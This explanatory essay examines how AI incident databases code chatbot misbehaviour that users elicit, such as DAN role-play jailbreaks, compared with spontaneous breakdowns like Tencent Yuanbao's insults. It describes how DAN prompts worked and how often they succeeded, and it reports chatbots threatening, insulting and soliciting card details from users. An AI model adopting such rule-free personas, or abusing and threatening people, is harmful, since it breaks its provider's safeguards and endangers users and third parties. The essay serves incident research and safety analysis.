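# User-Elicited Personas and Spontaneous Character Breakdown in the Coding of AI Incidents

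## What incident coders decide, and where the user's part comes in

AI incident databases are public records of events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributed to harm or nearly did. For each event, an editor or, increasingly, a language model writes a short account and fills in fixed fields for who built the system, who used it, who was harmed, and what caused the event. The cause is hard to code for chatbots because when a reply is abusive or lawless, the user may have asked for it or for something entirely different.

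In April 2024 a Wall Street Journal reporter followed a TikTok trend and turned ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, into a boyfriend called Dan, short for "Do Anything Now". *I Tricked ChatGPT Into Being My Boyfriend. He Got Spicy Real Fast* (2024) describes an instruction to answer every question twice, once under the usual rules and once as Dan, who could break them all. Dan soon became sexually explicit. The character also asked for credit card information and claimed to know a hit man. Over 13 conversations the app warned of possible policy violations 24 times, but OpenAI never cut the reporter off.

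In January 2026, a user asked Yuanbao, an assistant that the Chinese company Tencent builds into its messaging app WeChat, for help with code for a sticker feature that had stopped responding to double-clicks. According to Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026), Yuanbao called the request "stupid" and told the user to "get lost". Tencent checked its logs and apologised. *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the user "did nothing wrong to trigger this response" and reports that, according to Tencent, no employee had written the reply. Tencent has little reason to clear a user falsely, so its finding deserves some weight, although nobody outside the company has seen the logs.

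The AI Incident Database, an open archive with human editors, includes both events. On the page for the Dan affair, *Incident 677*, a machine classification lists the main cause as "Human" and the intent as "Intentional". For Yuanbao, *Incident 1382*, the entries are "AI" and "Unintentional". *Incident 420* has the same entries as Yuanbao, although it concerns users who got round ChatGPT's filters from late 2022, some of them by creating personas. Incidents 677 and 420 therefore list opposite causes, even though both involve users persuading ChatGPT to break its rules. Incident 420 combines eleven news reports and posts, several of them about racial bias, which may explain its label.

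### Records, and the people who use them

An AI incident is an event that implicates an AI system in alleged harm or near harm. An AI issue is a hazard or possible harm that has not yet led to such an event. The usual example is a paper that demonstrates a weakness in a model but involves no victim. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) also distinguishes an incident's record from the reports that support it, which are mostly news articles. The record is an editor's short summary of what the reports allege, and the editors do not investigate every claim themselves.

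Incident coding means assigning a recorded event to fixed categories such as mechanism, actors, intent and harm. Attribution is the coder's judgement of how far the system, its provider, the user or someone else caused the event. The provider is the company that builds the model or offers the chatbot, and the deployer is whoever puts the system to use in a given setting. In some schemes the user can be a deployer. For example, the deployers listed for the Dan affair include TikTok users and the reporter.

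Human editors added 362 incidents to the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger collection in which language models sort news stories and write the summaries, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merged these two with a third public repository, AIAAIC, and counted 9,001 incidents since 2016. The OECD's monitor supplied 6,129 of them, so most public incident records come from automated processing of news stories.

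People want these records for different purposes. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) write in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that their archive aims to make similar incidents less likely. The OECD wants evidence for policy. *Whose Risks Count?* compares incidents with the disclosures of the companies involved.

Others try to measure trends, and what the user did can affect their counts. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found twelve records for 2025. Six concerned individuals, three were composite accounts of many cases, and three were safety tests in which testers had elicited the harmful replies. Those tests are good evidence of a weakness in the models,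 but they can't reliably show how often people in distress encounter it.

### How a chat model comes to have a character

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing. Predicting a novel or a forum quarrel well requires a model of how each speaker would go on. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the language model therefore learns to simulate many characters, which they call personas. In post-training, developers give it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it until the Assistant's lines are helpful and accurate. A persona is the character a language model speaks as, and this training makes the helpful assistant the default.

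Training does not rigidly fix that default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) treats how reliably a model stays in character as an open question, and Anthropic's *Persona vectors* calls the company's shaping of character "more of an art than a science". Marks and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, are unsure how complete their account is.

When somebody uses the product, the model also receives a system prompt and the user's messages. The provider or deployer places the system prompt before the conversation to instruct the assistant how to behave, and the user usually can't see it. The model processes the whole text so far, including its own earlier replies, and continues it with the Assistant's next line. A strange early reply is therefore part of the text that the model uses to produce every later one.

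*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) puts this dependence into a formula. Write $\theta$ for the trained model, $c$ for a system prompt that requests a persona $p$, $x$ for the situation the model has to respond to, and $y$ for the reply. A score $s_p(x, y)$ measures how strongly a reply displays the persona. Because the model draws its reply from a range of possible ones, the quantity of interest is an average over replies:

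$$E_p(\theta; c, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)}[s_p(x, y)]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability distribution over replies. The average can be low under the default prompt and high once $c$ includes a request for $p$, even though $\theta$ is the same. In the Dan episode, the request was in the user's message instead of the system prompt, but it had the same effect. *R²A* (2026) describes a two-step process in which the context makes some personas more likely than others, and the persona then shapes the reply. The two steps describe the model's behaviour and do not require two separate parts inside it.

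The user's words are therefore always among the causes of the output, along with the training and any system prompt, so pointing out that the user typed something explains very little. It is more informative to compare the reply the user got with the replies an ordinary message would have drawn. The Wall Street Journal's reporter made a different, rough comparison by trying similar requests on other products. GPT-4 was harder to push than the older GPT-3.5, the search assistant Perplexity refused 14 of 20 prompts, and Google's Gemini never broke. The prompts varied and only one person did the testing, but the spread suggests that the providers' choices mattered a good deal even when the user was plainly trying to elicit the behavior.

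The averaging matters for Yuanbao too. A model with tens of millions of users will occasionally produce a very unlikely reply, and The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) quotes Tencent as calling the insult "a low-probability anomaly" of the model's output. But the article also reports that the same person was insulted twice within two hours. That would be a remarkable coincidence if each reply carried a tiny, independent chance of abuse, so something in the conversation, or in the state of the service that day, had probably raised the odds.

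### Inclusion, mechanism and responsibility

The user's part in an event affects three questions differently: whether the event counts as an incident, which mechanism produced it, and who is responsible for it. These questions are easy to confuse.

A user's request for the behaviour does little by itself to determine whether coders include an incident. The OECD's definition covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of a system, and the AI Incident Database accepts deliberate misuse. Elicitation, meaning anything in the user's messages that asks for, invites or presses towards the behaviour later reported, matters mainly through its effect on harm. A user who asks for a foul-mouthed character has little reason to complain about the swearing, but what the character supplies might harm a third party. The harmed parties listed for the Dan affair are OpenAI, Perplexity and the general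 public, which is a fairly thin account of harm.

A reply the user did not ask for may still not count as an incident. Atherton and McGregor advise editors not to treat an offensive reply as an incident automatically, but to look for something more, such as psychological injury. By that standard the Yuanbao insult is a marginal case. The OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026) classifies it as an incident with psychological harm, based on reasoning written by a language model. Some legal reporting duties do mention elicitation explicitly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain deceptive behaviour by a model towards its developer, unless it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

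The user's request belongs in full under the mechanism. An engineer who wants to prevent another Dan has to know that a user asked for a character without rules, while an engineer at Tencent has to know that nobody did. A jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model break its provider's rules, is both an act by the user and a failure of the safeguards. Atherton and McGregor therefore treat misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways of looking at an event, but a coder whose form has room for only one main cause has to choose among them.

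The parcel firm DPD's chatbot shows how arbitrary that choice can be. In January 2024 a London musician chasing a missing parcel tested the chatbot's limits, and it swore. Fortune (2024) quotes the bot promising to help "even if it means swearing", which reads like an answer to a request. It also quotes DPD blaming an error after a system update. The request and the update may both have contributed, since the update could have loosened a restriction that the customer then tested. The OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) mentions the testing but attributes the swearing to the update.

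Coders agree less about how a system failed than about what harm it caused. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), coders annotated 1,331 incidents involving children by hand. On a sample of 150, their agreement was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The distinction between improper and malicious use, which depends on what the user was trying to do, was among the most difficult. In *Whose Risks Count?* two coders agreed closely about providers (0.86 to 0.92) but less consistently about deployers (0.66 to 0.84). Better definitions would solve only part of the problem. Paeth and colleagues observe that a causal claim is about what would have happened without the system's behaviour, and that the facts needed to judge it, including text that users gave the model, may be permanently lost.

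Responsibility depends on what each party knew, what it could have prevented, and what it owed to whom, none of which a description of the mechanism includes. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Wall Street Journal that the company was aware ChatGPT could generate this sort of content. A provider that knows of a way around its rules is in a different position from one surprised by a new trick, even if the user typed the same words in both cases. Atherton and McGregor warn editors that implicating a system in an event does not mean that its developer acted unlawfully, and that several parties, including users, may be responsible. By the same reasoning, coding the main cause as "Human" does not clear the provider of responsibility.

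### From a direct order to no visible cause

An elicited persona is a character the model adopts because the user asked for it or steered towards it. The degree of elicitation varies, from ordering the model to play a character, as the reporter did with Dan, to steering it gradually. In the long conversation that a New York Times columnist had in February 2023 with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, no single message explains where the exchange ended up. Persona drift is movement away from the assistant character during a conversation, whether or not the user intended it.

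Further along, the user brings an innocent task and something about it disrupts the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues note that Google's Gemini models sometimes express extreme distress when they struggle with difficult coding problems. In February 2026, a man in Xi'an asked Tencent's Yuanbao for a festive New Year image. After he tried several times to have it changed, Yuanbao replaced the greeting with an obscenity about his mother. Tencent blamed abnormal output in "multi-turn interactions", according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026). These are spontaneous breakdowns, in which the model departs from the assistant character although the user neither asked for this nor steered towards it. The user's requests may still have helped to set off the breakdown.

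Breakdowns with no visible cause are at the far end, and the January insult looks like one, though later findings could change that. Li reports an analyst's guess that the model had picked up abuse from programmers' notes in its training data. Both Yuanbao episodes also came while a user was asking for changes to existing work. If requests for revision raise the chance of abuse in that model, the January insult had a trigger in the user's messages, though nobody would call it a provocation.

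## What the main coding schemes record about the user

The AI Incident Database has no single form for recording causes. It hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and Sidhu and colleagues note that none covers every record. Coders of chatbot incidents can use four schemes in particular: the database's own editorial guide, a list of harm mechanisms from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a causal taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and a codebook that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote for 499 incidents involving generative AI. All four provide some way to record that a user's requests may have helped set off a breakdown, but the places for recording this do not correspond from one scheme to another.

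### Users as deployers

Atherton and McGregor give editors a but-for test for deciding whether an event implicates an AI system. The editor asks whether, "without the system's action, output, omission, or delegated authority", this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way. The system need not be the only cause, or even the main one.

A user's provocation hardly affects whether an event is included. If a chatbot threatens someone who has been goading it, the event passes the test because the threat would not have happened without the chatbot. The threat might not have happened without the goading either, but editors apply the test only to the system. The test does not determine how much responsibility the user and the system each bear.

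The guide offers three lenses for that. Misuse means that a person intentionally uses AI to cause or facilitate harm. Failure means that a system does something harmful "contrary to the intended task or reasonable expectations". Security covers attackers who exploit a vulnerability or an unsafe permission. Someone who gets a chatbot to break its rules just to see what happens fits none of these well, because they exploit a weakness but intend no harm. The phrase "reasonable expectations" comes closest to a test of elicitation, since a person who asks for swearing can reasonably expect it. But Atherton and McGregor do not specify whose expectations count, and the record has no field for the lenses.

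The deployer field covers anyone who selected, operated, authorised or "intentionally used" the system, and typical entries include users and attackers. An entry of "chatbot users" shows that people used the product, but not whether they typed a jailbreak or made an ordinary request.

The free-text description has room for more detail. Atherton and McGregor suggest about 500 characters on what happened, how AI contributed and who suffered harm. They also tell editors to leave out speculative motives and their own reading of anyone's intent. This is sensible in an archive of allegations, although a joke and an attack differ largely in the user's motive. An editor can still report what the user requested without guessing why, but no rule requires it.

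What the user does can also determine whether a reply is recorded at all. An offensive reply can count as an incident if, for example, it causes psychological injury, someone relies on it, the harmful interaction is repeated, private information is disclosed, or there is a credible chain of events leading towards harm. Security demonstrations that hurt nobody and errors confined to testing are presumptively excluded, though there are exceptions, such as the safety tests among the self-harm records that Mengesha and colleagues found. Many elicited replies are therefore left out, because the people who elicit them are often testers or are simply amused. This makes the elicited behaviour in the database unrepresentative, and its frequency there is a poor guide to how often users provoke chatbots.

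Elicitation should matter again when editors receive a report of a similar event. They may file the new event as a variant of an old one if it involves the same system, substantially similar causative factors and similar harms. Suppose the same chatbot threatens two people, one of whom had asked it to play a villain. The harms are similar, but the causative factors arguably differ, and Atherton and McGregor advise linking such events as related incidents when the mechanism differs substantially. Editors can follow this advice only if someone recorded the request when the first event was filed.

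### Jailbreaks as attacks, threats as failures

CSET's coders have tried to record intent since their first taxonomy, which had a field for the "probable level" of intent. In the AI Incident Database, that field marks 72 incidents as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear. The second edition, summarised on the database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, set out the elements of AI harm, including an entity that experienced the harm and a direct link to an AI system.

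Building on that work, Hoffmann (2025) studied more than 200 incidents in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, derived six mechanisms, and then checked them against a random sample of 200. The intentional mechanisms are harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a working system does damage because someone put it in the wrong setting.

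Hoffmann classifies jailbreaking as an attack and attributes the harmful intention to the attacker. Hoffmann lists generative systems that "threatened users" under AI failures, a category for errors, malfunctions, poor performance and bias that the developer, deployer and user generally did not expect.

By definition, an attack requires that the user intend harm, while a failure requires that the user be surprised. Many people who provoke chatbots meet neither condition, because they mean no harm and expect the model to break its rules. Their actions do not count as misuse either, because Hoffmann deliberately limits that category to malicious cases and excludes milder ones such as having a chatbot do one's homework. A coder classifying a playful jailbreak therefore has to stretch one of the definitions, and that choice determines whether the event falls in the intentional or unintentional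 half of the scheme.

Hoffmann acknowledges that the divisions are rough. Several mechanisms can operate at once, and attackers often break into a system to misuse it. Intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard somewhere in the middle. That discussion is mainly about developers and deployers, but it applies equally to users, who may be curious, bored, malicious or in distress.

The label also affects the conclusions people draw from the totals. AI failure was the most common mechanism in the random sample, at 89 of 200 incidents. Hoffmann infers that companies' methods for testing and managing risk are inadequate or not properly applied, "assuming use according to developers' instructions". A threat made after an hour of goading may not meet that assumption. If it doesn't, but coders still label it a failure, it is wrongly counted as evidence for Hoffmann's conclusion. The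 effect on the 89 is probably small, since the category also includes car crashes and wrongful arrests, but it would be larger in a count restricted to chatbots.

Hoffmann also uses "deployer" more narrowly than the database's editors do. In Hoffmann's example, OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, and the people who talk to it are users. The same person can therefore count as a deployer in one scheme but not the other, so combining figures from the two schemes is risky.

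### One main cause

MIT's taxonomy was first used to sort risks that people had written about, and was later applied to events. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected risks from existing frameworks, and its March 2026 version covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It classifies each risk by entity, intent and timing, with exactly one value for each. The table gives the current definition of each value and the number of incidents with that value on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page in mid-2026.

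| Field | Value | Definition | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | "a decision or action made by an AI system" causes the risk | 699 |
| Entity | Human | "a decision or action made by humans" causes the risk | 281 |
| Entity | Other | the risk "arises from human-AI interaction rather than either agent alone", or the cause is ambiguous or unspecified | 8 |
| Intent | Intentional | "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" | 416 |
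| Intent | Unintentional | "an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal" | 560 |
| Intent | Other | no clearly specified intent | 12 |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | before deployment of the AI | 22 |
| Timing | Post-deployment | after training and deployment of the model | 958 |
| Timing | Other | both phases, or no clearly specified time | 8 |

Only 8 of 988 incidents are coded "Other", the category that seems to fit a conversation that goes wrong through the contributions of both sides. Among the risks that Slattery and colleagues coded, the share was 21%. Part of the gap may come from the wording. The database's page still carries an older definition, under which the coder picks the entity presented as the main cause and keeps "Other" for causes that are ambiguous or are neither human nor AI. This definition omits interaction between the two. News stories also tend to name a culprit more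 readily than abstract descriptions of risk do. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents taken from news, keeps MIT's three fields but allows only "AI system" or "human" as the entity.

The older definition gives "generating harmful content" as an example of the AI value and "improper use of AI systems" as an example of the human value. An abusive reply that a user coaxed out of a chatbot fits both, and the definition has no rule for choosing between them.

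The coder's choice of entity can also determine the intent field. An outcome is intentional if somebody pursuing a goal expected it, but the definition does not specify whose goal. The Carnegie Mellon researchers interpret intent as that of whichever entity the coder has already selected. On that reading, a coder who blames the user for a jailbreak will probably enter "Human" and "Intentional", while one who blames the model will probably enter "AI" and "Unintentional". A single judgement then makes the two records differ in two of the three fields.

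A language model makes these judgements. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that feeds every raw report on an incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which summarises the event, assigns the codes and writes a short justification for each. Readers can check the stored justifications to see whether the model identified the user's request and how it interpreted it. Mylius also warns that the tool misclassifies some incidents. The results feed a public tracker that covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page.

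The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but limited. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human reviewers coded ten incidents separately and then agreed on an answer for each. Eight language models coded the same ten, and on the causal fields every model matched the agreed answers more often than the two reviewers matched each other. But one of the three causal fields is timing, where about 97% of the database's incidents have the same value, so a third of the ratings were probably easy. The MIT team also chose the ten incidents to cover all seven of its risk domains, which left little room for incidents in which users provoke chatbots, so the test cannot show how well the classifier handles them.

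According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, about half of all incidents in the tracker now count as intentional. That share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that the classifier attributed to humans. Deepfake scams are a much more likely explanation than a surge in users mistreating chatbots. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports a steady rise in the share of fraud and scams, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of the incidents.

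### What counts as a use-related failure

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a Carnegie Mellon study by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), found use-related failures in 301 of 499 incidents drawn from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. It defines these failures as problems that arise from using a system, through "either user error or user intention".

Two of the researchers trained together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and met to resolve every disagreement. For each incident they recorded the type of output, up to two harmed parties, up to two harms and every failure mode that applied. Recording every failure mode is an advantage over MIT's scheme, which records a single main cause. When a lawyer files a brief with invented cases, for example, the coders can record both the model's hallucination and the lawyer's failure to check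 the cases.

However, few of the 301 incidents resemble provoking a chatbot, and a person who goads one into abusing them fits none of the four categories. Malicious use (198) means using generative AI to facilitate harm to other people, often with deepfakes. Undisclosed or unwelcome use (80) includes passing off generated work as human. Improper use (23) covers professional or regulated tasks whose results the user failed to review, and contested use (7) covers disputes over whether anyone used AI at all.

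Li and colleagues code jailbreaks elsewhere in their codebook, under "lack of robustness against adversarial prompting", which they applied 19 times and class as a failure of development and evaluation. Hoffmann classifies the same act as an intentional attack by a user, so adding up the categories puts jailbreaks on the user's side in one study and the company's side in the other. A further code, "unanticipated use", appears only six times. It covers developers' failure to foresee a plausible use of their product, which is close to what lawyers call foreseeable misuse.

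Li and colleagues wrote in their preprint that use-related issues "caused" most of the incidents, but changed this to "associated with" in the published version. The published wording is the right one to quote because, as they explain, incident reports rarely contain enough information to establish causation.

### One invented conversation under four schemes

The following case is invented. A man asks a general-purpose chatbot to play a foul-tempered barman and insult him. It does, and he enjoys it. He keeps the game going for twenty minutes and at one point mentions the street he lives on. The barman then tells him that someone will be waiting outside his door that night. The man writes that he has had enough and wants the normal assistant back. The chatbot repeats the threat and names the street. Nobody comes, but he sleeps badly for two nights and tells a local newspaper.

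The user asked for rudeness, so the insults came from an elicited persona. He did not ask for the first threat, though his request made it more likely, because a model playing a vicious man will continue as a vicious man might. He had withdrawn the request before the second threat. A fair account of the user's part would have to separate these three stages.

| Scheme | Likeliest code | Code if the coder blames the request |
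|---|---|---|
| Atherton and McGregor | Incident, if the lost sleep amounts to psychological injury; the user is a harmed party | The same, with the user also named as a deployer |
| Hoffmann | AI failure (unintentional) | Attack on an AI system (intentional) |
| Slattery and colleagues | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Human, intentional, post-deployment |
| Li and colleagues | Failure to comply with contextual norms, perhaps also failure of safety guardrails | Lack of robustness against adversarial prompting |

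The middle column seems the better reading. The man meant no harm and did not expect a threat, so the case fits Hoffmann's definition of failure rather than attack. Li and colleagues say a failure to comply with contextual norms occurs when a system does not meet the user's expectations, and a threat against the man's home goes well beyond a game of insults. MIT's codes are less certain. Under the 2026 definitions, a coder could reasonably choose "Other" for the entity, because the threat grew out of the exchange between the man and the system. A coder who chooses "Human" also has reason to doubt "Intentional", since the man's goal was to hear insults.

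The schemes also differ if the man is less upset. If he had laughed at the threat and gone to bed, an editor following Atherton and McGregor would probably have left the event out. When Li and colleagues could not tell whether harm had occurred in a case from their own sample, they coded the worst case they could imagine. If a newspaper story had left out how the man felt, they would have recorded a frightened user.

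The most likely codes don't preserve the three stages. They leave out the barman, the step from insults to threats, and the request to stop, which is probably the most useful fact for an engineer. They also omit whether the company allows rude characters, which matters to anyone deciding if asking for one was a jailbreak. Some of this could be missing before coding begins, for example if the newspaper printed only the last screen of the conversation. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping logs of how users interacted with a system so that investigators can trace causes, but acknowledge that these logs raise privacy concerns.

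Suppose a woman asks the same chatbot for a soup recipe and receives the same two threats. Her case is a spontaneous breakdown, but it would receive the same codes as the barman case most likely would. Hoffmann would class it as an AI failure, MIT's taxonomy as "AI, unintentional, post-deployment", and Li and colleagues as a failure to comply with contextual norms. Anyone using those codes to count spontaneous breakdowns would therefore include both cases. An editor could distinguish them in the database's free-text description with one short sentence saying that the man had asked for an abusive barman.

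## DAN prompts: a character the user asked for

Incident coders rarely see what a user typed before a chatbot misbehaved. The DAN prompts are an exception, because their writers posted them online and competed to improve them.

### From Reddit to TikTok

ChatGPT had been public for about two weeks when DAN appeared. Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, credits DAN to a student who posts on Reddit as walkerspider. He had seen other users build "evil" versions of the chatbot and wanted a neutral one, which took about an hour and a half of testing. In his original exchange, which Kotaku reproduced, the character gives the date as 14 December 2022. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits a different Reddit user with the first guide, dated 15 December.

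The DAN prompt told ChatGPT to pretend to be another AI that was free of OpenAI's rules, could do things ChatGPT could not do at the time, such as browse the internet, and would present unverified information. The user was therefore asking partly for invention. When DAN confidently made up the time of day, it did what the user had requested, so a coder should not file the reply as an ordinary factual error.

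A second version appeared within days, and more came as users noticed that certain words made ChatGPT drop the character. OpenAI tightened its filters around the time of version 3.0, in early January 2023. Version 5.0, on 4 February, added a pretend penalty for refusing, and version 6.0 and a simplified variant followed three days later. That same day, Vice reported what looked like new filters and called the contest "something like an arms race". Its reporters got ChatGPT to play DAN, but it still refused to say the worst word it knew. A model can play the character and still keep its limits, so a DAN prompt in a transcript does not prove that the safeguards failed.

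People kept using the character after these versions fell out of use. In March 2024, videos of people flirting with a voice version of Dan spread on TikTok, and the Wall Street Journal's reporter took up the trend a month later.

### What the prompts could do

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from tags that users had attached. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, nearly four in five of which shared only one.

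Shen and colleagues then sorted prompts with similar wording into 131 groups, which they call communities. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts. The original DAN and its close variants formed the earliest and most widely spread of the larger communities. Its first prompt in the data dates from 8 January 2023, so the collection misses the character's first weeks. Its last prompt dates from October 2023.

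For the experiment, Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the eleven largest communities. GPT-4 wrote 390 questions, which the researchers reviewed, in 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, such as fraud, malware and legal advice. The researchers asked each question five times with each prompt, which made 107,250 samples, and tested six models. An attempt succeeded only if the reply answered the question. They also asked the questions without any jailbreak. The table gives success rates for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT.

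| Area | Plain question | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| All 13 areas | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |

The plain questions show how the model responds without a jailbreak, which incident records usually don't. For fraud, whether the model answered depended almost entirely on the jailbreak. For political lobbying, the model answered almost every plain question, and jailbreaks slightly lowered that rate on average because some of the characters interfered with answering. If DAN had written someone's lobbying emails, the coder would have little reason to blame the character, since ChatGPT would probably have written them anyway.

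Five prompts succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for more than 240 days. The average success rate on GPT-3.5 changed little between the March and June 2023 versions, then fell to 10.3% in the November version. That version refused even to add one and one when the question came with a blocked prompt. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard against the prompts themselves.

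Fixed jailbreak templates almost never work against recent models. Franco (2026) tried six kinds, including DAN-style role-play, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, and succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Attacks in which another model keeps revising the prompt still succeeded about 5 to 9% of the time.

### Why DAN is the clearest case of elicitation

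The user of a DAN prompt writes or pastes in the character and understands that it is a performance. In several versions, the user asked for ChatGPT's ordinary answer next to DAN's to compare the two. The user also wants the output and often publishes it. The writer of version 5.0 told Getahun that it was "a fun task" and that part of the interest was how popular the post would become. For these users, the character broke down when ChatGPT went back to answering as the helpful assistant.

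The replies also closely matched the tone requested. In tests by Shen and colleagues, one community's prompts demanded profanity in every sentence, and software rated more than 22% of the resulting replies as toxic, compared with 0.01% for the original DAN family, which made no such demand. This is good evidence for attributing a reply's tone to the person who specified it.

Published DAN prompts show what users asked for, but people post the replies that amused or shocked them most, so DAN screenshots are poor evidence of how often the model produced such replies.

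### What the request leaves unexplained

Many people who used DAN had not written it. From September 2023, websites supplied more than three-quarters of the new jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues found, and users had begun to package prompts and models together as a service. A user who pastes in a prompt knowing what it is for has still elicited the result. But users who open a ready-made character on a website may never see its instructions or type anything unusual. In that case, the person who packaged the character elicited the result. A coder should therefore record who wrote the instructions as well as who sent the message.

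The user's agreement to the role-play also doesn't cover the people targeted by DAN's output if somebody circulates it. Vice lists outputs that include a set of terms common in racist and homophobic arguments and a story about a secret society making a virus.

The output can also go beyond what the user had in mind. According to Getahun, a user asked one version of DAN for something that would break OpenAI's guidelines, without specifying what, and it offered to "endorse violence and discrimination". Walkerspider's supposedly neutral character considered the "context" of Hitler's atrocities. It is fairer to judge whether a reply was requested by comparing it with the question the user had just asked the character, because DAN's name, read literally, would cover every possible reply. By that test, the Wall Street Journal's reporter asked for the flirting but not for Dan's request for credit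 card information.

OpenAI also knew about the weakness, which adds to its share of the responsibility. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and three other model developers, but only LMSYS had acknowledged them by the time the team submitted its paper. Yet OpenAI had been revising its filters since at least January 2023. The jailbreak prompts also resembled ordinary requests for role-play in games and stories, so a filter strict enough to stop all of them would probably block harmless fiction too.

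The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* found that testers could bypass every system they examined. Protection varies with the stakes. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that a bypass took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A provider can defend putting biological misuse first and tolerating a character that swears, but that choice is much harder to defend if the same gap lets the character help with fraud.

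### Play, testing and harmful help

People ask for a character without rules for different purposes, and the code should reflect those purposes. Many of these requests are playful. Fortune (2023) quotes a researcher who places jailbreakers in a tradition of breaking new technology that dates to the telephone hackers of the 1950s, and describes a jailbreaker who preferred the unrestricted model's imitations of Ernest Hemingway. If the reply stays playful and harms nobody, there is no incident to code. If it harms someone, the coder should record an elicited persona and treat the harm as unintended. In MIT's taxonomy, the 2026 wording of "Other" fits such a case better than "Human" and "Intentional".

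Other users are testing the system. The writer of DAN 6.0 told Vice that exposing ChatGPT's failures would help its programmers, and Sean McGregor, whose organisation runs the AI Incident Database, told Getahun that jailbreaking helped OpenAI patch its filters. A successful test that hurts nobody is an AI issue, and coders should attribute the weakness to the safeguards. The most useful details to record are the version of the model, the number of attempts, and whether the tester told the provider.

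A user who wants instructions for a crime is misusing the system, and CSET's practice of filing jailbreaks as attacks fits these cases well. The code should record the user's intent as deliberate and, if the form allows a second cause, add the failed safeguard. It should also distinguish obtaining instructions from using them. *ChatGPT Incidents and Issues* (Lam, 2023) describes how users tricked ChatGPT into explaining how to make bombs or commit murder. Nobody knew whether anyone had followed the instructions, and the only damage Lam identifies is to OpenAI's reputation. On that evidence, these cases are closer to issues than to incidents.

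Coders can rarely tell the purpose from the prompt alone, since all of these users can use the same text. One person can also have several motives. The writer of version 6.0 wanted to help programmers, but also objected to what he saw as political bias and to restrictions in general. Coders can avoid guessing by recording what the user asked the character to do, and whether the user then posted the answer as a joke, reported it or acted on it.

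### What bug-reporting programmes accept

Providers pay outsiders to report flaws, but most of their reward programmes exclude ordinary jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) opened a programme for safety problems in March that won't reward jailbroken output such as rude language or easily found information. It may make an exception for a flaw that could lead directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. Anthropic's public programme also excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, but its May 2026 policy gives an email address for reporting them.

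Google directs jailbreak reports to the feedback function inside its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, explain that this function captures the user's context and the model version, which Google's staff need to diagnose the problem. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* confirms that jailbreaks earn no reward under that program.

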